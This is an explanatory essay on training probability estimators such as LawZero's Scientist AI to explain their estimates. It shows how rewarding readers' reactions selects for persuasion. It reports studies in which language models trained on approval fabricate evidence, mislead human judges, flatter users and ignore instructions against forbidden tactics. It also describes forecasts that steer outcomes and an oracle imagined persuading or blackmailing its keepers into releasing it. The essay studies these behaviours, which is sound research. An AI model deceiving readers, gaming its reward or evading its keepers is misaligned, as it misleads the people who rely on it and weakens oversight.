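# Rewarding probability estimators for explanations that convince their readers

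## Probability estimators, their explanations, and what training can reward

A probability estimator is a trained system that takes a statement and some context and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of how likely the statement is to be true. Older estimators each handled one kind of question, such as whether it would rain tomorrow or whether a borrower would default. Estimators built with the methods behind large language models can take almost any claim that fits in a sentence, and they can write out reasons for the number. People who read those reasons may change their minds or plans because of them.

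How to train a probability estimator to explain its estimates is an unsettled question in AI safety. Developers could reward explanations that readers find convincing or satisfying. But a system trained that way might simply learn to convince, and it would then have a stake in the beliefs of people who consult it for its neutrality. The question matters especially to LawZero, a research organisation whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero wants its main project, the Scientist AI, to explain its estimates without having preferences about how the world turns out.

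### The estimate and its target

Let x be the context, y the statement, q the probability that the estimator returns, and z its explanation. Suppose x is a report that a cargo ship left port two days behind schedule, and y is the statement that it will dock in Montreal by Friday. The estimator might return q = 0.2 and explain in z that ships on this route rarely make up two days and that the docks have a backlog.

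The statement has to be either true or false. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) allow a sentence about rain in Montreal on a given date but exclude "Red is the best color". A claim that a particular person prefers red would qualify.

The usual ideal for q is the Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior, which spreads weight over hypotheses about how the world works before any data come in, typically with more weight on the simpler ones. Hypotheses that predicted the data well then gain weight and the others lose it. The posterior probability of y is the share of the weight that falls on worlds where y holds, counting only worlds where x holds. With P₀ for the prior and Dₙ for a dataset of n observations, this is

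P(y | x, Dₙ) = P₀(y and x and Dₙ) / P₀(x and Dₙ).

The right-hand side contains a prior, a dataset and a question, with no term for what the person asking would like to hear or what she will do with the answer. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the posterior as their standard of honesty. They call an estimator honest if its answers are calibrated, non-strategic and depend only on the prior, the class of models and the data. An honest estimator can still be wrong, because thin data or a bad prior will produce a bad posterior. A neural network can also do no more than approximate the posterior, since nobody can compute it exactly over so large a space of hypotheses.

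Many of the statements people care about are latent, meaning that nobody observed whether they are true, so the estimator must infer it. Statements about what somebody meant by a remark are latent, and so are most claims in a text, since the text shows only that somebody made them. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with pages asserting that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would drift towards repeating them. An estimator that treats each page as a record of who claimed what would learn a lot about the people writing the pages, but would still have to infer the shape of the Earth from its other evidence.

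### Scoring a probability

Training requires a score, and some scores reward exaggeration. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines a proper scoring rule as one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true expectation of the quantity being forecast. For a true-or-false statement, that expectation is the probability that the statement is true.

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are the most widely used proper scoring rules in this field. The Brier score is the squared error (q − y)², where q is the estimated probability and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is ln q if the statement is true and ln(1 − q) if it is false. It is never positive, and values nearer zero are better.

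Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.7. An estimator that reports 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 0.9 instead, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, when the evidence supports p and the estimator reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is uncertainty that no report can remove. The second is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q = p.

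The table repeats the calculation for several reports and adds a rule that looks just as reasonable, the absolute difference between q and the outcome.

| Report, when the evidence supports 0.7 | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic score (nearer zero is better) | Expected distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
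| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.30 |

Under the distance rule the best report is 1.0, so training on it would turn any estimate that favors one outcome into a certainty. The two proper rules differ mainly at the extremes, where the Brier penalty for a confident wrong estimate is at most 1 and the logarithmic penalty has no limit.

### What training can reward

Say the ship docks on Saturday, so that y was false. A trainer now has a choice of what to score.

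She can score **the probability against the outcome**. The estimate of 0.2 earns a Brier score of 0.04 regardless of the explanation, z. Training on this score does not directly reward or penalize z, which could be sound, empty or nonsense.

She can score **the explanation's contribution to the probability**. Suppose the estimator returns 0.6 when it answers without writing anything down, and 0.2 after writing out the point about the backlog. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.04, and she credits the explanation with the difference. If the outcome is never observed, she can instead check whether the statements in z and their probabilities fit the data, each other and the final estimate. LawZero's design does roughly this, using a trained component called the Explainer to propose the latent statements.

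The trainer can instead score **the reader's reaction**. After a shipping clerk sees the estimate and the explanation on Tuesday, the trainer asks her for a rating, measures how far her belief moved, or records whether she rebooked the lorries. Any training signal of this kind is a reader-based reward. It doesn't depend on when the ship docks.

Reader-based reward is already common practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe the method as explicitly rewarding outputs for their downstream effects on the evaluators' preferences. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Bengio said that companies train systems to please us, and that systems pick up implicit goals both from this training and from imitating human text. His diagnosis appears in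 the interview's opening as an explanation of behaviour that others have observed, without an experiment that separates the two causes.

### Why anyone asks the reader

It would be easy to conclude that a sensible developer never lets readers near the reward. But consider what people want explanations for.

If the clerk sees only the number 0.2, she can do little except act on it or ignore it. If she also sees the reasons, she can check them, and she may happen to know that the docks cleared their backlog yesterday. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe this sort of checking in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, where a person or another AI asks the system to go deeper into why each argument holds. People also learn from reasons. A mathematician gains something from hearing that a conjecture is 95 per cent likely to be true, but she would much rather have a sketch of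 the proof. Bengio and colleagues (2026) use a proof sketch as their example of the trace of statements their system could return with its number. Reasons also help people decide how far to rely on an estimate. If the whole forecast rests on one old report from the harbour office, the clerk may want to telephone before she acts.

The reader knows better than anyone whether the explanation was clear and whether it addressed what puzzled her. A score for z's contribution to the estimate does not directly measure this. For example, a line of private abbreviations might improve the estimate a great deal without teaching anyone anything.

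Readers' ratings are also practical because they arrive within minutes, while outcomes may take years or never come. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that for most of the topics on which we would like predictions, such as what people actually want, we have no ground truth, only records of what people said. A developer who needs a training signal for explanations on those topics will naturally think of asking readers to rate them. But training then optimizes the rating, which can rise without the explanation becoming any more useful.

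### Preferences without feelings

Saying that such training gives an estimator a preference means that the estimator becomes disposed to select outputs for their effects. It does not imply that the estimator feels or wants anything. Fornasiere and colleagues similarly define a system as goal-directed if it breaks a prior symmetry by favouring one outcome in its environment over another, all else being equal. A chess engine favours winning over losing in this sense.

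Their other example is a classifier. If it is trained on the logarithmic score, it has no preference, because the observations alone determine the score, but it does have a preference if its designer counts one class double. For example, when the evidence is evenly balanced and errors on true statements count twice, the best probability to report rises from one half to two thirds.

That classifier leans towards an answer regardless of who reads its output. A persuasive preference is instead a learned disposition to choose outputs for their effect on what readers believe or do. This definition is broad enough to include a good teacher, who picks examples for their effect on a pupil's understanding. The disposition is awkward in an estimator because readers take the number and its reasons as a report on the evidence, and don't allow for anything else having influenced either.

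Having such a disposition is different from being able to foresee effects. A capable estimator should be able to assign a probability of, say, 0.9 that a given paragraph would convince a given reader, and 0.4 that a drier version would. These are predictions about a person, like the predictions about the ship. The estimator aims at the effect only if it then writes the first paragraph because of its higher probability of convincing the reader. Bengio and colleagues base their whole design on this distinction. They argue that an honest estimator can model planning, deception and even the consequences of its own published answers without choosing its answers to bring about those consequences.

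Training that rewards only accuracy can still reward an estimator for influencing its readers. For example, an estimator might publish the probability that a bank will fail. If it announces 0.05, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.05. If it announces 0.99, they rush to withdraw and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Both announcements are calibrated, but the expected Brier score is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second. Lower scores are better, so an estimator scored on what happens after people read its forecasts does better by causing the run. Researchers call it performative prediction when a forecast influences the outcome it predicts. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that an estimator that takes its own influence into account may have an incentive to select answers that make themselves come true.

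Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a remedy for this in 2017. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. On all other occasions the system that gave the answer gets no reward. Its best policy is then to report what would happen if nobody saw the report. They tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, so a company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast earned 7.8 if the forecast was 6. The network's error went to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because it had learned to predict profits in the absence of a published forecast. The remedy therefore sacrifices some accuracy, and it requires questions precise enough to be scored automatically.

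An outside observer cannot directly see whether a system is aiming at an outcome or merely predicting. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for a statistical sign of aiming, which is behaviour that reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. One misleading explanation would be weak evidence that a system prefers to persuade its readers, but thousands that all pushed readers the same way, against the evidence, would be strong evidence.

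### From oracles to the Scientist AI

The worry that an AI's answers can influence the people who read them is older than language models. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined the "Oracle AI", a system that acts in the world only by answering questions. The design is attractive because such a system seems to have little power. They concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges, and reviewed methods for controlling it.

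Five years later, Armstrong and O'Rourke made the pessimistic assumption that an oracle of unlimited intelligence already wanted to escape and might persuade its keepers to release it through feigned benevolence, bribery or blackmail. Besides the unread answers, they proposed an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe replies. Neither proposal leaves much room for explanations. A short list of replies rules out free prose. Unread answers can be any length, but the automatic marker can score only what it can compare with the world, and it can't judge the quality of an explanation that way.

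In posts from 2024, Bengio proposed a system that considers every hypothesis compatible with the data, weighted by its posterior probability, and rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause serious harm. He wanted people to be able to inspect the hypotheses, and suggested a training term that favours those that survive translation into ordinary language and back. Training would then use a mechanical test to encourage readability, without requiring a reader's approval.

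The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues developed this into the Scientist AI, a system meant to explain what it observes rather than act on the world by copying or pleasing people. It would give explanations for events along with their estimated probability. By 2026 the emphasis had moved to how the estimator might acquire a preference. Older work on oracles tried to contain a system that had already been built, whereas Bengio and colleagues want to train the system so that preferences are unlikely to form. They therefore forbid any training signal that favours an estimator because of what happens after its answers are released, a condition they call consequence-invariance. So far they have offered a set of requirements and a theorem that depends on assumptions about training. LawZero says that work on the system itself is under way.

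In their overview, Fornasiere and colleagues identify two problems for the design: how to keep training from giving the estimator unintended preferences, and how to let the system reason and give explanations while the estimator stays neutral. To solve the second, they assign the reasoning to a separate generator. They accept that it will sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that a neutral estimator evaluates them. This protects the probability estimate more directly than it protects a person who reads the arguments.

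## How rewarding the reader's reaction selects for persuasion

An estimator can become persuasive without anyone intending it. If readers' reactions enter the reward, training reinforces whatever moves readers, including things that have nothing to do with the evidence. This can distort the reported probability, the explanation and even the event being forecast. A short calculation shows how each distortion arises, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements.

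### The probability

Suppose a trainer scores estimates with the Brier score and adds a bonus because readers like confident answers. Leaving out a constant that no report can change, the expected reward is

−a(q − p)² + bq.

Here p is the probability that the evidence supports, q is the probability that the estimator reports, a is the weight on accuracy, and b is the weight on readers' taste for a high number. The reward peaks where its slope, −2a(q − p) + b, is zero, so the best report is

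q = p + b/(2a).

With p = 0.6 and b/a = 0.2, the estimator maximizes its reward by reporting 0.7. This exaggeration loses it 0.01a in accuracy and gains it 0.02a from its readers.

Any positive b, however small, moves the best report away from p, even when the accuracy term is heavy. The accuracy penalty grows with the square of the error, so it is almost flat around the honest report, where an error of 0.01 is penalized by only 0.0001a. The bonus grows in direct proportion to the exaggeration, so a small enough exaggeration gains more from the bonus than it loses in accuracy. Making accuracy ten times more important makes the exaggeration ten times smaller but does not remove it.

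The formula above rewards only high numbers. If readers like decisiveness in either direction, and the bonus grows with the distance from one half, the same weights push an estimate of 0.6 up to 0.7 and an estimate of 0.4 down to 0.3. When the evidence is evenly balanced, reporting 0.4 or 0.6 earns more than reporting 0.5. An estimator fully adapted to this reward would never report a number between 0.4 and 0.6.

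A constant exaggeration is fairly easy to detect when outcomes become known. If only 60 per cent of the statements that the estimator rated at 0.7 were true, someone can subtract 0.1 from its future ratings. Latent statements have no such record of outcomes.

### The explanation

A careful trainer might ask readers to judge only the explanation, not the number. Suppose the estimator holds q at 0.6 and drafts 16 explanations for it. A reader scores each draft, and training reinforces the one she scores highest. Her score is the sum of the draft's evidential merit (how well it sets out the evidence) and its rhetorical appeal (everything else about it that pleases or convinces her). Across drafts, merit and appeal are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for merit and 2 for appeal.

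The total score has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 3.95 on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for independent normal quantities like these that divides the gain between true quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Merit contributes a fifth of the variance, so about 0.79 of the gain is in merit and the other 3.16 is in appeal.

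| Drafts to choose from | Average merit of the winner | Average appeal of the winner | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.46 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 16 | 0.79 | 3.16 | 2.37 |
| 64 | 1.05 | 4.19 | 3.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 5.80 | 4.35 |

The ratio stays at four to one, so the gap widens as selection gets stricter. Reinforcement learning produces the same ratio. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the usual form of this training, which maximizes reward while penalizing departures from the original model. In the ideal case, the training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization. For the drafts above, this raises average merit by β and average appeal by 4β.

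Merit does rise, so the reader gets a better explanation than a randomly chosen draft. But selecting on merit alone would have raised it by 1.77, more than twice as much. She also can't tell from her own reaction how much of the 3.95 comes from the evidence. If she treats all of it as evidence, she overrates the draft's merit fivefold.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that merit and appeal are independent. If a draft pleases its reader only because it sets out the evidence well, so that appeal is always twice merit, then choosing the best of 16 raises merit by the full 1.77, and appeal is no concern. But appeal could also be negatively correlated with merit, for example because the caveats that make an explanation accurate also make it dull. At a correlation of −0.5, the selection doesn't raise merit at all, and at −0.8 it lowers merit by 0.79.

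Readers can also help by checking what they read. If checking cuts the standard deviation of appeal from 2 to 0.5, the best of 16 drafts has an average merit of 1.58, close to the maximum. But checking takes time, and a reader can verify every statement in an explanation without noticing what is missing.

Errors in real rewards can do more harm than independent noise would. Under the normal distributions above, more selection always brings more merit, even if most of the gain goes to appeal. But Gao and colleagues found that optimization can eventually make answers worse. They used a large reward model, a network that scores answers, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and then optimized language models against the smaller ones. The large model's scores for the answers first rose and then fell. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) attributes the decline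 to dependence between error and quality, since the answers that a reward model overrates most may also be bad.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example of such a decline. As the number of candidates grows, the average true reward of the winner rises from about 0.31 to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 because selection settles on a single overrated answer. That answer rarely appears among a handful of candidates but almost always appears among thousands. In a variant where the overrated answer is already common, selection makes the result worse from the start.

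Selection amplifies whatever the reward favours, and a reward learned from people's preferences sometimes favours telling them that they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the ones where correction scored higher.

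### The event itself

A convincing explanation can change what people do, as the published number alone did in the example of the failing bank. Suppose dockworkers will vote on a new contract, and the estimator publishes the probability that they accept it. If it publishes a dry explanation, the probability of acceptance stays at 0.5, and the estimator correctly reports 0.5. If it publishes a stirring account of why acceptance is likely, enough of them change their minds to raise the probability to 0.8, and the estimator correctly reports 0.8.

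Even a correct report has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 after the dry explanation (p = 0.5) and 0.16 after the stirring one (p = 0.8). Training that scores the estimator after the explanation is released therefore favours the stirring version by 0.09, even though nobody rated the explanation. This is as large as the penalty for a report that was off by 0.3. An explanation that talked the members out of the contract, lowering the probability of acceptance to 0.2, would also score 0.16, so the training rewards making the vote predictable in whichever direction is easier.

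Proper scoring rules were not designed for this situation. McCarthy (1956) explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) built a general framework for cases where that assumption fails. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

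Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two possible goals of training. A *performatively optimal* predictor has the lowest expected loss on the outcomes that its own predictions help produce. A *performatively stable* predictor has the lowest expected loss when the outcomes its predictions help produce are treated as fixed, so retraining on them doesn't change it.

In a version of their biased-coin example, the probability of heads is 0.6 plus a quarter of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. The stable forecast is about 0.633, which matches the resulting probability of heads. The optimal forecast is 0.7, although it raises the probability of heads to only 0.65. The forecaster scores better at 0.7 because the gain from a more predictable coin outweighs the small penalty for misreporting. The estimator with the readers' bonus also reports 0.7, but this forecaster does so without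 any bonus for confidence.

Larger penalties for misreporting shrink this distortion but don't remove it. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit whose expected penalty rises with the size of the misreport. Where forecasts pull outcomes towards themselves, no finite penalty makes the honest report the best one under a strictly proper scoring rule, unless the true probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. This is again because the expected penalty barely changes around the honest report.

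Even an honest forecaster could have some choice over what happens. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank run for which a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would be exactly right once published. The expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so training a system to minimize that score discourages a forecast of 0.6.

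A good forecasting record therefore can't rule out steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape the data while making predictions that no computationally feasible test can distinguish from the true outcomes.

What training favours depends largely on how it uses the outcomes. If it compares candidate estimators by their accuracy after release, it favours those that made their readers predictable. If it instead holds the observed outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, no candidate gets credit for having changed them. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of the second kind lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. When several honest forecasts are possible, the one that training reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point.

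Bengio and colleagues ban rewarding an estimator for the effects of its released answers. The ban also covers choosing between saved versions of the estimator, because picking the version with the smallest error after deployment would reward influence even if no single training step did. Later outcomes may be used only as ordinary observations in the dataset for a future training run.

This removes the reward for steering, but forecasts can still affect the world. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where methods that look for a stable predictor converge on the one with the highest loss on the outcomes it produces. Users get a bad result even though the methods aren't designed to produce one.

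### Habit, skill or preference

These calculations show which outputs training favours, but not whether the estimator acquires a preference for persuading readers, because other dispositions could produce the same explanations.

The estimator might have picked up a habit of style, such as opening every explanation with a vivid anecdote because readers in training liked anecdotes. It could have this habit without representing the reader at all. It might instead have a skill at persuasion, which it uses when someone asks for a speech or an advertisement but not when someone asks for a neutral account. If it had a preference for persuading readers, it would act on that preference whether or not anyone asked for persuasion, and it would change its methods when they stopped working.

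A single explanation can't separate these possibilities, but changing the circumstances can.

| Change | Habit of style | Skill used on demand | Persuasive preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reader distrusts anecdotes | Anecdotes continue | Style adapts if the task is to persuade | Style switches to whatever moves this reader |
| The task is a neutral summary | Anecdotes continue | Persuasion stops | Persuasion continues, perhaps less visibly |
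| The topic is unfamiliar | Anecdotes continue | Persuasion appears on request | Persuasion appears unasked, by new means if necessary |
| Nobody will read the explanation | Anecdotes continue | Persuasion appears only on request | Persuasion loses its purpose and should fade |

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. They trained small language models to act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, with another language model as the juror. The prosecutor received a fixed list of evidence and had three turns to argue for conviction. Its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

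When the juror's initial belief was 0.1, a hundred training steps raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Claims of invented evidence rose from about one per case to more than six. The same model played the juror and counted these claims, so the exact totals may be inaccurate.

Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind were among the tactics most closely associated with a high final belief, but logical argument was also associated with it. Rewarding belief shift therefore reinforces both honest and dishonest tactics, and training can produce whichever is easier to find.

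Wei and colleagues then tested the trained models on new topics, such as persuading a buyer to view a house or a patient to follow nutrition advice. Invented claims increased there too, which is some evidence that the habit isn't limited to courtroom tasks. But both tasks still involved persuading someone, so they don't show what the models would do if asked for a neutral explanation. That case matters most for determining whether the models learned a skill or a preference.

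Some of the inventions may not have been deliberate either, because the models may have mistaken them for evidence. When Wei and colleagues showed the models invented claims and asked whether they were true facts of the case, models from later in training accepted more of them. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because they also trained models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, and those models used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

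Models did not reliably follow instructions to behave well. When Wei and colleagues listed the forbidden tactics in the prompt, a model sometimes acknowledged the list in its written reasoning and then used the tactics anyway. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that training models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users increased deception despite explicit instructions to be truthful. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which studied human participants, found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results count against the idea that models have learned a skill they use only when asked, but they fit a strong habit about as well as a preference.

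Also, a reader-based reward may not produce a preference, because selection needs variation. The formulas of Shapira and colleagues imply that if the original model always or never shows a trait, reweighting its answers leaves the trait as common as before. The reward doesn't create new behaviour, though exploration during training may supply it.

The reward may also be too short-term to favour anything ambitious. Bengio and colleagues argue that reliably achieving an unlikely outcome requires some signal of how close each attempt came. A reader's rating provides such a signal, but usually only for one reaction to one explanation. The estimator gets no credit for influencing one reader now in order to sway another next month. It could learn a real preference from these ratings that still extends no further than the current conversation.

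The variety of readers probably matters more than either of these points. Suppose an anecdote raises the rating by 1 with readers who like anecdotes and lowers it by 1 with readers who don't, while a list of figures does the reverse. If every reader in training likes anecdotes, always using one earns an average of 1, and modelling the reader adds nothing. If one reader in ten dislikes them, always using one earns 0.8, while adapting to the reader earns 1. If the readers divide evenly, the averages are 0 and 1.

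An estimator trained against a single model reader with constant tastes can end up learning just one style that suits that reader. Training on the reactions of millions of people, with their earlier messages in the context, rewards the estimator much more for working out what will persuade each person. It might still learn only a long list of rules about types of reader. To find out, one would have to give it readers unlike any in training and ask it for a neutral explanation.

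## Experiments on explanations judged by people

The models that learned to prosecute Old Bailey cases argued before another language model, which may not be persuaded by the same arguments as a person. Other researchers have tested explanations on human readers, and the most informative experiments measure how convincing an explanation is separately from whether its conclusion is right. But most of these studies concern political arguments or answers to questions, and very few trained a model on readers' reactions.

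### Counting accepted wrong answers

A developer can't tell from readers' approval alone whether training has improved a model. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, and readers accept 40 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. After training, they accept 70 answers instead of 60. If they still accept 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the model now gets 75 right. But it might still get only 50 right, with readers accepting 30 of the wrong ones instead of 20.

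The false positive rate, which is the share of a model's wrong answers that readers judge to be right, distinguishes these cases. In the example, it stays at 40 per cent if the model improved and rises to 60 per cent if its wrong answers only became more convincing. The share of right answers that readers accept matters too, because readers who had become more trusting would accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

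Probabilities complicate the count, because an estimate of 0.6 isn't wrong just because the event doesn't happen. The nearest equivalent is to ask readers for their own probabilities after they have seen the explanation, and to score those. Suppose the evidence supports 0.6 and the estimator reports 0.6, but a persuasive explanation leaves a reader at 0.8. Her expected Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.24 she would have gotten by copying the estimator's number.

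### Training a model on approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted a language model's wrong answers before and after ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote a program to solve a puzzle.

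For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and the other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they gave a reward when a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. A pilot study had shown that people checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as two people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

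The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. Wen and colleagues had dropped candidates who did badly in a trial phase, including readers who agreed blindly with the model. The judges had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. Each task used 250 questions.

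| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts of all kinds, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. On the reading task, human judges accepted slightly fewer wrong answers before training than the half expected by chance, and clearly more than half afterwards.

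The last two columns also give a rough estimate of how acceptance of right answers changed. Accepting more wrong answers raises both approval and mistakes, while accepting more right answers raises approval and lowers mistakes. So if correctness had stayed exactly constant, the rise in accepted wrong answers, as a share of all answers, would be half the sum of the two changes. With the imitated verdicts, that is (6.0 + 15.6)/2 = 10.8 points, so accepted right answers fell by 4.8 points. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accepted wrong answers rose by 8.4 points and accepted right ones by 1.0. With programs, the whole increase in approval of about 14 points came from wrong answers. Greater trust among the judges doesn't explain these results by itself, because it would have raised acceptance of right answers too.

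The judges worked at least as hard after the model's training as before it. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71 and 90 per cent of the judges made more mistakes after training, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people can't account for the result.

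The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the model made up plausible statistics and argued consistently for its choice, so judges could no longer use inconsistency as a clue that its answer was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so judges relied on their own tests. In one case, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The original model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, but its error was easier to find.

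Wen and colleagues calculated the rate of accepted wrong answers only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each reading question has just one wrong option, so both versions were defending the same answer and only their arguments differed. For the reading questions, the comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the explanation. This matters because training covered the answer and the argument together, so the model could also have learned to choose answers that are easier to defend. The two effects can't be separated this way in the programming task, where the program is the answer.

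A control experiment suggests that the choice of reward was responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct, the models gave more correct answers, and the rate of accepted wrong answers rose much less. On the reading task, however, the arguments stayed unconvincing because the reward did nothing to improve them, and judges often answered that they were unsure.

They also tried a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of falsehood. It had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. That model may have picked up convincing habits without representing its answers as false, or the detector might have relied on the wrong sign.

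The experiment is limited evidence about estimators. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are old by now, and the judges worked under time pressure. The judges could state their confidence, but the payments discouraged them from answering "50 per cent", so their answers can't be read as probabilities. The models gave no probabilities, and an estimator that displayed 0.55 beside a persuasive argument might mislead fewer people than one that gave only an answer.

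Later work found a similar pattern in what models write. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements all became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace. The paper counted misleading language, whereas Wen and colleagues counted people who accepted a wrong conclusion, so its result supports their explanation of the effect but does not repeat their measurement.

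### Longer explanations and surer readers

Explanations can make readers overconfident even if nobody has deliberately trained a model to write them that way. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 Americans a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The study used three models from the GPT and PaLM families. Participants never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers had calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

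The study compared the two kinds of confidence by calculating the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but the confidence of participants who read the standard explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

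Another experiment compared explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident after a short explanation than after a bare statement, and more confident still after a long one. But they didn't get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The extra length therefore made explanations more convincing without helping readers judge the answers, and a reward based on readers' confidence would encourage it.

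People were also much less confident when the explanation began with a statement that the model wasn't sure. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an honest explainer by keeping only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. On those trials, participants' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But matching the wording didn't improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. An accurate statement of uncertainty can help readers judge how far to rely on an answer, but most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to do better than the model. Across these experiments, participants followed the model's choice 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions.

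Nobody trained a model for this study, so it can't show where the overconfident explanations came from. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that preference training may have rewarded long, assured explanations because people like them, or that a model that has already stated an answer may go on to write whatever text best fits it. An estimator would print its number next to the explanation, but Steyvers and colleagues deliberately withheld the number, so length might affect an estimator's readers less.

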